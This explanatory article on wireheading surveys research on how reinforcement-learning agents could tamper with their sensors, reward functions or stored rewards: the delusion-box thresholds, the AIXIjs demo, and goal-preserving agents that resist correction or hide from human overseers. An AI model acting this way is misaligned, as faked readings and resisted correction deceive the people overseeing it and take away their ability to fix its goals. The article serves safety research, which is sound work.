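# Wireheading in AI agents that can modify their own sensors

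## What wireheading is, and where an agent can interfere

Wireheading is behaviour in which an artificial agent raises its own reward, or improves what it perceives, by interfering with the measurement instead of achieving what its designers wanted to measure. It is studied mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Designers pick a reward that should go up when the task goes well, so that an agent that maximises the reward will do the task. But a sensor and a program usually produce the reward, and an agent that can interfere with either may be able to raise it without doing the task.

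### The rats behind the name

The name goes back to an experiment at McGill University in the early 1950s. James Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain roam an open field, where a hand-held button triggered quarter-second bursts of current. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he noticed that the rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever for only a brief pulse to the septal area of the brain. The pulse reinforced the pressing about as well as natural rewards do, so they inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains.

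*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that when the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in its first hour in the box and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal sent current to a rewarding site, the rat pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour, and with the best-placed electrodes the rate reached 7,000 an hour. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to get to the next pedal, and they tolerated far more pain to reach it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

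Olds's records of continuous sessions are mixed. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, further forward, seemed to become satiated. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, and only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. Popular accounts are more dramatic, such as the one on AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, which says some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Olds thought the current excited cells that normally pass on the effects of food and sex, so the animal received the signal of a meal without the meal. The same kind of short circuit can occur in machines. Larry Niven later coined the word "wireheading" in a 1969 science fiction novella.

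### From the floor to the reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional robot that cleans an office. One version of this robot would earn reward whenever its camera shows no dirt. The signal starts with the state of the floor. Light from the floor reaches the lens. This light is an outside stimulus, which is anything in the world that acts on a sensor, whether it arose naturally or somebody arranged it. The camera, which is the sensor, turns the light into an image. The image is a reading, which is what a sensor reports, whether or not it matches the world. A program called the reward function checks the image for dirt and outputs 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. The robot stores that number, its reward, and its software uses the stored numbers to choose the next action. The action changes the floor, and the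 cycle repeats.

The designers intended the robot to get from 0 to 1 by cleaning. But every link in the chain is a physical object or a patch of memory, and a capable enough robot could interfere with any of them.

| Stage | What the robot could do there | Does the camera still show the dirt? |
|---|---|---|
| State of the floor | Cover the dirt with a rug | No |
| Light reaching the lens | Close the lens cap, or hold up a picture of a clean floor | No |
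| Camera reading | Rewire the camera so that it always outputs a stored clean image | No |
| Reward function | Edit the program so that every image earns a 1 | Yes |
| Reward | Overwrite the stored number | Yes |

The floor gets no cleaner in any of the five cases. The table has no row for the choice of action because the reward takes effect there, and there is no later step where the agent could inflate it.

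*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reward function tampering from input tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent improperly changes the rule that computes reward or the feedback that trains it. Overwriting the output of the program that computes reward also belongs in this category. The paper gives the example of a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule alone and gives it false information about the world. The paper's hypothetical example is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

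Taping a picture in front of the lens is hard to define as tampering because the camera still works properly, showing whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at how the reading relates to the features of the world that matter for the task, here the dirt. Tampering occurs when the agent pushes that relationship outside its intended range of variation. Turning the camera also changes the relationship, but designers expect that, so it isn't tampering. The definition works, but it depends heavily on what counts as "intended".

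People can also be part of the chain that produces an agent's reward. If an office manager presses a button whenever the robot has missed a spot, the robot could hide while she is around so that she never presses it. Amodei and colleagues worry that an agent whose reward passes through a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that human.

Whether any of this is worthwhile for the robot depends on what it values. A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to obtain something else it values. If the robot's terminal value is reward, the clean floor and the picture in front of the lens are both only instrumental goals, and which one it pursues depends on how much effort each takes and how much reward each brings. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can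 cause the event and the event increases its observed reward.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, drew the chain of causes leading to the reward as a diagram and numbered the points where an agent could interfere. When reward comes straight from the state of the world, the agent gains nothing by corrupting its observations, since no causal path leads from them to the reward. That path exists once the reward function works from observations, as it must in any real robot, and the agent then has a reason to corrupt them. They add two more points for an agent rewarded according to its beliefs about the room, which could edit the stored belief or replace the routine that updates it.

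### Why the standard model hides the problem

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back situations and rewards. Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors and sensing hardware as part of the environment. They also place rewards there, even though the robot presumably computes them inside its own body. They argue that the computation of reward has to lie outside the agent because it defines the task, and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will.

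This is a sensible way to set up a learning problem, since an agent that could redefine its task would have no fixed task to learn. But in this setup, only the definition keeps the robot away from the reward program, and the camera is already part of the environment, so the robot's actions can reach it just as they reach the floor. Amodei and colleagues point out that even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game needs some sensor or set of transistors to compute it, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware.

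*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can treat himself as indivisible because nothing he does in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power, is in Alexei's situation. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Its formula represents the environment as a program but doesn't represent the machine that runs AIXI. The paper calls agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

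A cleaning robot is in Emmy's position because its wiring and memory are objects in the office, like the desks. A dualistic model does not include the action "unscrew the camera and solder a new wire", so an engineer who reasons only with that model will not anticipate it, even though the robot may find it.

Majha and colleagues call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state of the environment, and partially embedded if they affect any other part of the diagram. By their definition, an embedded agent is wireheading when it acts on any of those other parts. This definition is clear but too broad. A robot that wipes a smear off its own lens has changed how it observes the world, so it counts as wireheading, even though most owners would want it to clean the lens. Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may include some desirable cases like this. Everitt and colleagues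 can exclude this case because a clean lens is within the intended range, but they have to consult the designers' intentions to do so.

### Which interference counts

In its narrowest sense, wireheading means interfering only with reward. AISafety.info describes a counter in the agent's head that measures its satisfaction; the agent is wireheaded if something reaches in and turns the counter up. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) similarly describes agents that shortcut the reward sensor. Broader uses of the word also include interference with the agent's senses. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017), for example, describes the agent taking direct control of "its reward signal and/or sensors".

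In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) uses examples to define the term even more broadly. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. It might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It might also seize all the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. If the AI instead filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result would be a disaster nobody asked for, but to Armstrong it does not look like wireheading, because air pressure really would rise everywhere.

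He thinks the cases differ in the size of what the agent manipulates. An agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel" that people set up to measure the goal, and the channel stops measuring it as a result. A barometer and the air just around it are tiny compared with the atmosphere, while carbon dioxide on a planetary scale is as big as the goal.

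Armstrong accepts that wireheading is a matter of degree, because a dome can be any size. If the domes grow until they merge into one dome around the planet, clear wireheading gradually becomes something that clearly isn't wireheading, with no obvious place to draw the line. One reader objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the intermediate cases never arise. That may well be right about which AIs we should expect, but it doesn't help classify a medium-sized dome if somebody builds one. The cleaning robot raises the same problem. A rug over one stain is like a dome over one barometer, but a new floor across the whole office leaves no dirt that anyone will ever encounter, and the owner might be content with it.

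Armstrong also holds that the same physical act can be wireheading or not, depending on what somebody wanted from the measurement. If two programs compete for the highest score and their makers do not care how the programs get it, taking control of the scoreboard counts as success.

All of these usages allow that an agent can earn undeserved reward without tampering with the measurement. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for earning undeserved reward by any means, and treat wireheading as one form of it. A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make messes to clean, and one rewarded for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain. In both cases the measurement is accurate, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. This happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the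 course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of that small game, but he would be more willing to use the word if the same trick appeared in a small part of a much richer game such as SimCity.

The distinction between wireheading and gaming a badly specified reward function is not always clear. Everitt and colleagues say that reward tampering excludes such gaming, but later describe input tampering as a type of gaming in which false information causes the reward function to give the wrong reward. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Everitt said that he had moved away from the word "wireheading" altogether, and translated Armstrong's definition as tampering with goal measurement. Majha and colleagues conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming (their term for exploiting flaws in the reward function) together make up all misalignment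 between an agent's goals and its designers'. That looks too strong, because a trained system may come to pursue an objective of its own that differs from its reward, a problem that Everitt and colleagues explicitly set aside as separate.

Another of Armstrong's readers doubted that the distinction between wireheading and ordinary reward hacking was worth keeping, because the cure for both is a reward function that matches the real goal. Africa and Ting (2025) argue in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification of the task, while wireheading calls for a design in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. This seems right for the bottom rows of the table, because no rule for spotting dirt, however careful, can withhold reward once the robot has replaced the rule. The camera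 is a less clear case. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function with access to the robot's whole history of actions and observations could, in principle, withhold reward from a robot that had just taped a picture over its lens.

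## Why an agent that can edit its inputs will do so

A robot that tapes a picture over its camera lens has replaced one input with another. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered the extreme case, in which an agent can replace anything it perceives with anything it likes. They compared four agents that reason the same way but value different things. They argued that an agent that values reward, reaching a goal, or predicting correctly will feed itself false inputs, and that only an agent that values knowledge will mostly leave its inputs alone.

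### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, which for the cleaning robot is the office. Between the office and the robot sits the delusion box, their name for any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they arrive. The inner environment produces an observation oₑ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result:

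o = d(a, oₑ)

The agent's action a appears in the function because the agent writes the function. Each action has two parts. One is an ordinary action, such as rolling forward, which goes to the inner environment. The other is a program, which the box runs on the environment's output. At the start, this program copies its input to its output, so the robot sees the office as it is. Later, the robot may send a program that ignores its input and outputs a picture of a clean floor, or one that leaves the picture unchanged and changes only the reward.

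Because the reward arrives as part of the observation, a single function covers everything from the picture in front of the lens to the overwritten number in memory, so the model does not separate input tampering from reward function tampering. The model also makes self-deception very easy. Rewriting the inputs takes no time or effort, the robot can keep acting in the office while it does so, and nothing in the office can read the program. The model also assumes that nothing can harm the agent while it deludes itself. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in the second half of their paper, where the deluded agents have to survive.

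### How the agent chooses an action

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner. Each starts with a weight for every program that might be its environment, and discards a program when its output conflicts with what the agent has seen. A history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that are consistent with it. The agent works out the value v of an action from two equations:

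v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

In the first equation, the agent multiplies the probability of each observation o that might follow action a by the value of the resulting history, then adds up the results. In the second, the value of a history is its utility u times a weight w for how much that moment counts, plus the value of the best next action. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation covers all the possible futures that count. The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

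Suppose the cleaning robot plans one step ahead and gets a utility of 1 if the next picture shows a clean floor. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to sweeping producing such a picture, so sweeping has an expected utility of 0.8. If it is certain that it has a delusion box, then running a program that outputs a stored picture of a clean floor has an expected utility of 1, so the robot runs the program instead of sweeping.

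The state of the floor has no term of its own in this calculation. Utility depends on the history, which contains only actions and observations, so dirt matters to the robot only as far as it affects what the robot will see. The four agents share this feature and differ in u and w:

| Agent | Utility of a history | Moments that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
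| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations first satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Every step, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the history becomes less probable | Only the moment m steps ahead |

### When faking reward beats earning it

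Statement 1 of the paper is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. This seems obvious if the agent knows it has the box, since it can program the box to give a constant reward of 1, the highest possible. But the agent has to discover that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau ask how confident it must be before it tries the box.

Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having a box, and r̄ the average reward per step that it expects to earn honestly if it has one. If the agent tries to use a box and one exists, it gets a reward of 1 at every step. If there is no box, it might get nothing. The expected reward from trying is therefore at least P per step.

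Honest work earns r̄ if there is a box. If there isn't, Ring and Orseau allow that honest work might earn the full 1. Honesty is then worth at most

P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄).

The agent is certain to prefer the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r̄). Moving the P terms to one side gives P(2 − r̄) > 1, and so

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that averages 0.2 from honest work will use the box by the time it is about 56% sure the box exists. At an average of 0.5 the figure is about 67%, and at 0.9 it is about 91%.

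The agent may well switch earlier than these thresholds, because the bound assumes the worst about the box and the best about honest work in a world without one. If honest work instead earns r̄ in either kind of world, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the agent switches as soon as P exceeds r̄. The threshold then falls to 20% for the agent that averages 0.2, but hardly changes for the agent that averages 0.9. Rewarding an agent more for honest work therefore delays the switch, but the threshold stays below certainty unless honest work earns the maximum reward.

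The reward-seeker needs to change only the reward, so it can still see the office accurately. Ring and Orseau compare the agent to a human drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason and take in information. They add that a Gödel machine would also use the box. A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. This requirement doesn't stop the machine from using the box, because doing so does increase its utility.

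In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) describes the delusion box as, in a sense, a formal version of wireheading. He points out that the argument does not depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities, so it would also hold for agents other than AIXI, including one that had settled on the single most probable model of its environment.

### A goal made of observations

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not remove the problem if the agent judges success by its observations. Suppose the robot's goal is to see a clean floor in each of four rooms, which requires at least four pictures. Sweeping the rooms and driving between them takes ten steps, while the box can play four stored pictures in four steps.

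Let n be the length of the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal (Ring and Orseau write it as |o⁺|), and l the number of steps on the honest route. The value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. Programming the box is therefore worth at least P · 2⁻ⁿ, and the honest route at most 2⁻ˡ, whether or not a box exists. The box is better once

P > 2^(n − l), which is the paper's 2^(|o⁺| − l).

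The honest route is worth 1/1,024 to the robot and the box is worth at least P/16, so the robot will use the box once P exceeds 1/64, or about 1.6%. This is Statement 2. The threshold is far lower than any of the reward-seeker's thresholds.

The threshold is low largely because the discount is steep. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1%, the same calculation would give a threshold of 0.99⁶, or about 94%. This more patient agent would still prefer a box it was sure of, but it would need much more evidence before trying one. The bound also implies no incentive to cheat when the honest route is as short as the goal sequence. If the goal were ten clean pictures in a row and the robot could start taking real ones at once, faking them would save no time.

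Unlike the reward-seeker, this agent has to replace the pictures themselves, so while the box is running it cannot see the office.

### Prediction and the blank screen

The prediction-seeking agent gets its utility from correctly predicting its next observation. Studying the world carefully might help, but the agent can also make its observations easier to predict, and Statement 3 is that it will do so.

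The agent predicts using the environments that still fit its history, and each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of their total weight. If the agent's actual environment starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the agent can make at most about ten errors, since ten halvings divide the total by roughly a thousand. More complex environments start with less weight, so the agent can make more errors in them.

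Together, the environments that contain a delusion box have more weight than the one the agent is actually in, so the agent can learn that it has a box before it learns what its world is like. If the environments with a box have a combined weight of one in eight and the agent's actual office has a weight of one in a billion, the agent makes about three errors before it is convinced that there is a box, and about thirty before it learns the details of the office.

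Once environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. With an unchanging black screen, for example, it predicts black at every step and is always right. Any glimpse of the office might cause another error, so the agent stops learning about the office while it still knows hardly anything about it. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are closer to human drug users than the reward-seeker is, because both lose touch with the real world.

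### Why a knowledge-seeking agent escapes

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make ρ(h) as small as possible, which means using its experience to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Faked observations rule out few environments because the agent can already predict them.

Suppose 1,000 equally weighted environments fit everything the agent has seen, and 600 of them contain a box. The agent programs the box to show a clean floor, and a clean floor appears. This may eliminate the 400 environments without a box. But the box would show the same picture in all of the other 600, so showing it again eliminates none of them. Looking at the office can eliminate some, because what is there differs among the 600.

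In Statement 4, Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which leaves room for an occasional experiment. The statement also covers less than the paper's summary suggests. Their argument is about an agent that already fully knows how its environment responds, and they say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

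Randomness is a more serious problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) says the agent may prefer real observations if the programs in the box cannot generate random ones. If they can, the agent could fill its view with static. Any particular pattern of static is very improbable, so ρ(h) would keep falling while the agent learned nothing about the office. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) therefore treats this kind of utility as knowledge-seeking only in deterministic environments.

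The thesis behind *AIXIjs*, a set of browser simulations of AIXI and its relatives, tested this with a source of noise. The agents moved around a ten-by-ten grid in which a square next to the start produced random observations. Two agents that sought improbable observations, one of them with nearly the same utility as Ring and Orseau's, stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely. A third agent valued information gain, the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it was in. It explored normally because watching the noise did not change its beliefs.

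The difference also appeared in a grid without the added noise, where the only random element was a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. With a model that treated each square separately, the agent that valued information gain visited 98.8% of the reachable squares in 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The agent whose utility was nearly the same as Ring and Orseau's visited 86.9%, and the other agent that sought improbable observations visited 72.7%.

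*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the agent that values information gain does not count noise as information. This appears to fix the weakness in Statement 4, because static from the box would have no value to it.

### Why honest perception is not enough

An agent that sees the world accurately may still be useless to people. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that needs no teacher to set it tasks and whose only purpose is to explore its whole world as well as possible. A cleaning robot built this way would study a stain until it had nothing more to learn from it, and would spill coffee if that taught it more than mopping.

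If the designers added a reward for cleaning, the robot would value reward as well as knowledge and would again have a reason to fake the reward. BayesExp, for example, acts like AIXI most of the time but has bursts of knowledge-seeking that help it learn about its environment. Ring and Orseau's first argument still seems to apply whenever it goes back to collecting reward. Hibbard suggests giving an agent a knowledge-seeking utility function only during an initial training period, while it learns how its world works.

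Knowledge-seeking agents are not safe either. Hibbard warns that they may still take unintended instrumental actions. For instance, more cameras and computers would help a knowledge-seeking robot learn, and its utility function gives it no reason to ask before taking them. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, but this doesn't protect the people around it.

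Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited of the four for an artificial general intelligence. That would be reasonable if self-deception were the main risk, but seeking knowledge doesn't give an agent a reason to do a task such as cleaning an office.

### What the arguments assume

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems with proofs. Hibbard notes that the arguments for the first three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs. The two inequalities follow from their assumptions by simple algebra, but the claim that an agent will reach the thresholds is weaker.

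The agents in the model don't start out knowing that their actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that they have already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument requires. AIXI may not explore that much. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI explores too little to overcome the biases of its prior, the weights it starts with.

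*AIXIjs* includes an extreme example. An agent began with a strong belief that the squares next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points a step forever, while it would lose 1 point a step by waiting in the corner. There were no traps, but the agent waited in the corner for the entire run. A robot that held a similar belief about its own wiring might never find out that it could edit its inputs. The false belief would prevent wireheading, but the agent in the corner never collected any positive reward.

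Agents that explore enough to avoid this problem may destroy themselves instead. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to approach the best performance still available to them in any computable environment. To meet this guarantee, an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, for any event, either the event will happen or the agent will eventually lose the ability to bring it about. It applies this result to the agent's own destruction, and calls an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated.

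Using a delusion box is also an event, so the theorem seems to imply that such an agent will use the box unless it loses access first. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, and a reliable delusion box would violate that assumption. But Cohen and colleagues add that their results hold for all existing agents of this type even without the assumption. The exploration that Ring and Orseau take for granted is therefore possible in theory, but dangerous for the agent.

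Their ideal agents also cannot run on any computer. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of computable ones. Leike and Hutter prove briefly that no program can compute the prior AIXI relies on. If one could, a second program could use it to write a string of zeros and ones, always choosing a next digit that the prior gave a probability of one half or less. After t digits, the prior would give the whole string a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as the string grows. This contradicts the requirement that the prior give any string a program can write at least some fixed positive probability, however long the string becomes.

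Leike and Hutter show that, for knowledge-seeking agents that plan a finite number of steps ahead, a program can eventually settle on a nearly optimal choice, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough. The four statements are best read as claims about what an agent with a given utility function has reason to do. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems notice such reasons and act on them.

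### A planning agent that rewrites its own percepts

*AIXIjs* also contains a small demonstration of wireheading. A reward-seeking agent moves around a grid in search of a dispenser, which gives 100 points at a time in the standard version. On one square, the agent can modify its sensors so that every later percept contains a reward equal to the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶.

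This agent can run on a desktop computer because it considers only a short list of possible environments and plans approximately. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and favours the actions that turn out best. In the demonstration, it plans six steps ahead. It first explores the grid for the dispenser, but when the special square comes within six steps, it stops searching and heads straight there.

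The demonstration confirms that an ordinary planner will choose to wirehead when its model includes the option and the reward is large. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would discover the option, since this one evidently knew what the square did before visiting it. The reward is also far larger than any in Ring and Orseau's model, where rewards cannot exceed 1. Under the reasoning behind their first bound, an agent that could get 10¹⁶ points from the square, and at most 100 a step otherwise, would go to the square even if it thought the square had only a one in a hundred trillion chance of working.

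The thesis reports no success rate for this demonstration. In another of its experiments, which used the ordinary grid, the two agents that sought improbable observations collected more reward than the reward-seeking agent. They stayed at the dispenser because it was the only source of randomness left, but Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly. Giving it a larger planning budget made little difference, and he left open the possibility of a bug, which is some reason for caution about the software.

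After the agent reaches the special square, every percept includes the maximum reward no matter what the agent does. The agent no longer has a reason to look for the dispenser or to prefer one action over another.

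## Why an agent may protect its goal and still deceive its sensors

The agents in the last section changed what they perceived but kept their original values. An agent that can edit its own code could also change its values. A cleaning robot that gets a utility of 1 for a clean floor could give itself a new utility function that returns 1 whatever the floor looks like. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on how it evaluates the future. Some agents will protect their original function, but they can still feed it false readings.

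### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose for now that the robot's utility function can check the floor directly, without a camera. When the robot decides whether to replace this function, it can judge the outcomes only by the function it has now. If it keeps the function, it will go on sweeping and the floor will be clean. If it switches to one that scores even a dirty floor as perfect, it will have no reason to sweep and the floor will get dirty. The present function gives credit only for clean floors, so the robot keeps it.

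In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) built this reasoning into the Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program from the last section. Before rewriting itself, the machine must prove that switching to the new code now would bring higher utility than leaving the existing code alone. The value of leaving the code alone includes any better replacement the machine might find later, so it does not settle for the first small improvement. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, even the utility function, but it can adopt a new utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one.

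*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) extends the point to almost all systems that improve themselves. Omohundro calls the protection of goals a drive, meaning a tendency that will appear unless designers explicitly counteract it. He expects these systems to prevent modification of their utility functions and corruption of the mechanisms that measure their utility. The claim about measurement is hard to reconcile with Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which corrupts the measurement because it values the resulting number.

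Hibbard turned the argument about goals into a short proof. In his model, a policy π responds to a history h with two outputs: the next action a, and the policy π′ that will choose the action after that. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

Here u and ρ are the utility and probability from Ring and Orseau's equations, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts each step of delay. Hibbard's agent, π*, chooses the action and successor policy that together have the highest value. His Proposition 4 is that π* always chooses itself as its successor.

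The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π* hands over to some policy π′ because π′ has a strictly higher value. Both policies would face the same observations with the same probabilities, so π′ must do better than π* after at least one observation. The same function u scores both policies, so the utility at that moment is equal and cancels out. π′ must therefore choose a more valuable combination of action and successor than π* would. But π* makes the most valuable choice by definition, so no such π′ can exist.

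Hibbard assumes that the discount is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. For some agents, this last condition is the only thing that prevents them from damaging themselves.

### Three ways to value the future

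*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies which agents would change their own goals. In its model, each action has two parts, much as with the delusion box. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent uses from the next step on. The agent can select any function at any time. A real machine could do less, but a proof that such an agent will keep its goal also covers agents with fewer options.

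One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it enters the command depends on how it adds up future utility.

Let t be the present step, uₜ the present utility function, and hₖ the history up to a later step k. Each agent chooses the action that gives the highest expected value, E, of a sum over all steps from t onwards:

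- **Hedonistic:** E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ)], on the assumption that the present policy will choose every later action
- **Ignorant:** E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ)], on the same assumption
- **Realistic:** E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ)], on the assumption that whatever policy the agent has at each later step will choose the action at that step

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it would have at that step under its plan. The ignorant agent scores the whole future with its current utility function, but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it behaves. The realistic agent also uses its current function, but recognises that changing its goal would change its behaviour.

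Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the chess agent expects an average utility of 0.3 per step from playing well, for a discounted total of 3. Once it has entered the command, every move will satisfy it equally. Suppose its play then gets so careless that its average utility, measured by the original function, falls to 0.05.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of entering the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
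| Hedonistic | 3 | 10 | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 3 | 0.75 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The realistic agent counts 0.3 for the current move, which it can still play well, and 0.05 for each later one.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal in every situation, even if the agent correctly predicts how its behaviour will change. For an ignorant agent, no modification changes the value, so it may make a harmful one by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that keep choosing optimal actions by its original function.

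The proof for the realistic agent resembles Hibbard's but doesn't need his rule against pointless changes. Because the agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero, a successor that would blunder after even one of them has a strictly lower expected value, and the agent will not choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It might also adopt a successor that would behave badly in some situation, but only if its own actions never lead to that situation.

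Hibbard's proposition shows only that one optimal policy does not modify itself, and Everitt and colleagues point out that the same is true for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent rates every modification as equal to no modification, so a rule against changing for no gain will keep it intact. Without that rule, it might choose a modification that ruins it.

The results assume that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will perceive can depend on the modifications it has made. The paper calls this modification independence. The agent must also know which of its actions would modify it, and how. A real machine would have to learn this, and the paper leaves that case for later work.

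In the worst case, a hedonistic agent that has rewritten its goal will aim only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score, and people may find it hard to stop. It might equally be indifferent to being switched off. An ignorant agent could wreck its own hardware, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Designers typically build ignorant agents when they use a dualistic model, in which an agent's actions cannot affect the agent itself.

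The realistic agent protects its goal even when the goal is wrong. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. If they built it to learn its goal gradually, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning the goal, because a later version with revised goals would serve its present ones less well. It may also remove its tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

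### From the future reward function to the current one

In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that can edit its reward function. Let k be the present step, m the last step, Sₜ the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ the reward function in force at that step. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), for t from k + 1 to m.

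Since the later functions determine the later rewards, this agent can raise its total by changing either the world or the functions. The proposed solution changes one subscript:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), for t from k + 1 to m.

The agent still predicts future states, but it now scores them all with the reward function it has at step k. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to Schmidhuber. Replacing a later reward function with one that gives higher rewards no longer raises the agent's total reward. The agent cannot gain by editing the current function either, because that function is already in place when the agent acts.

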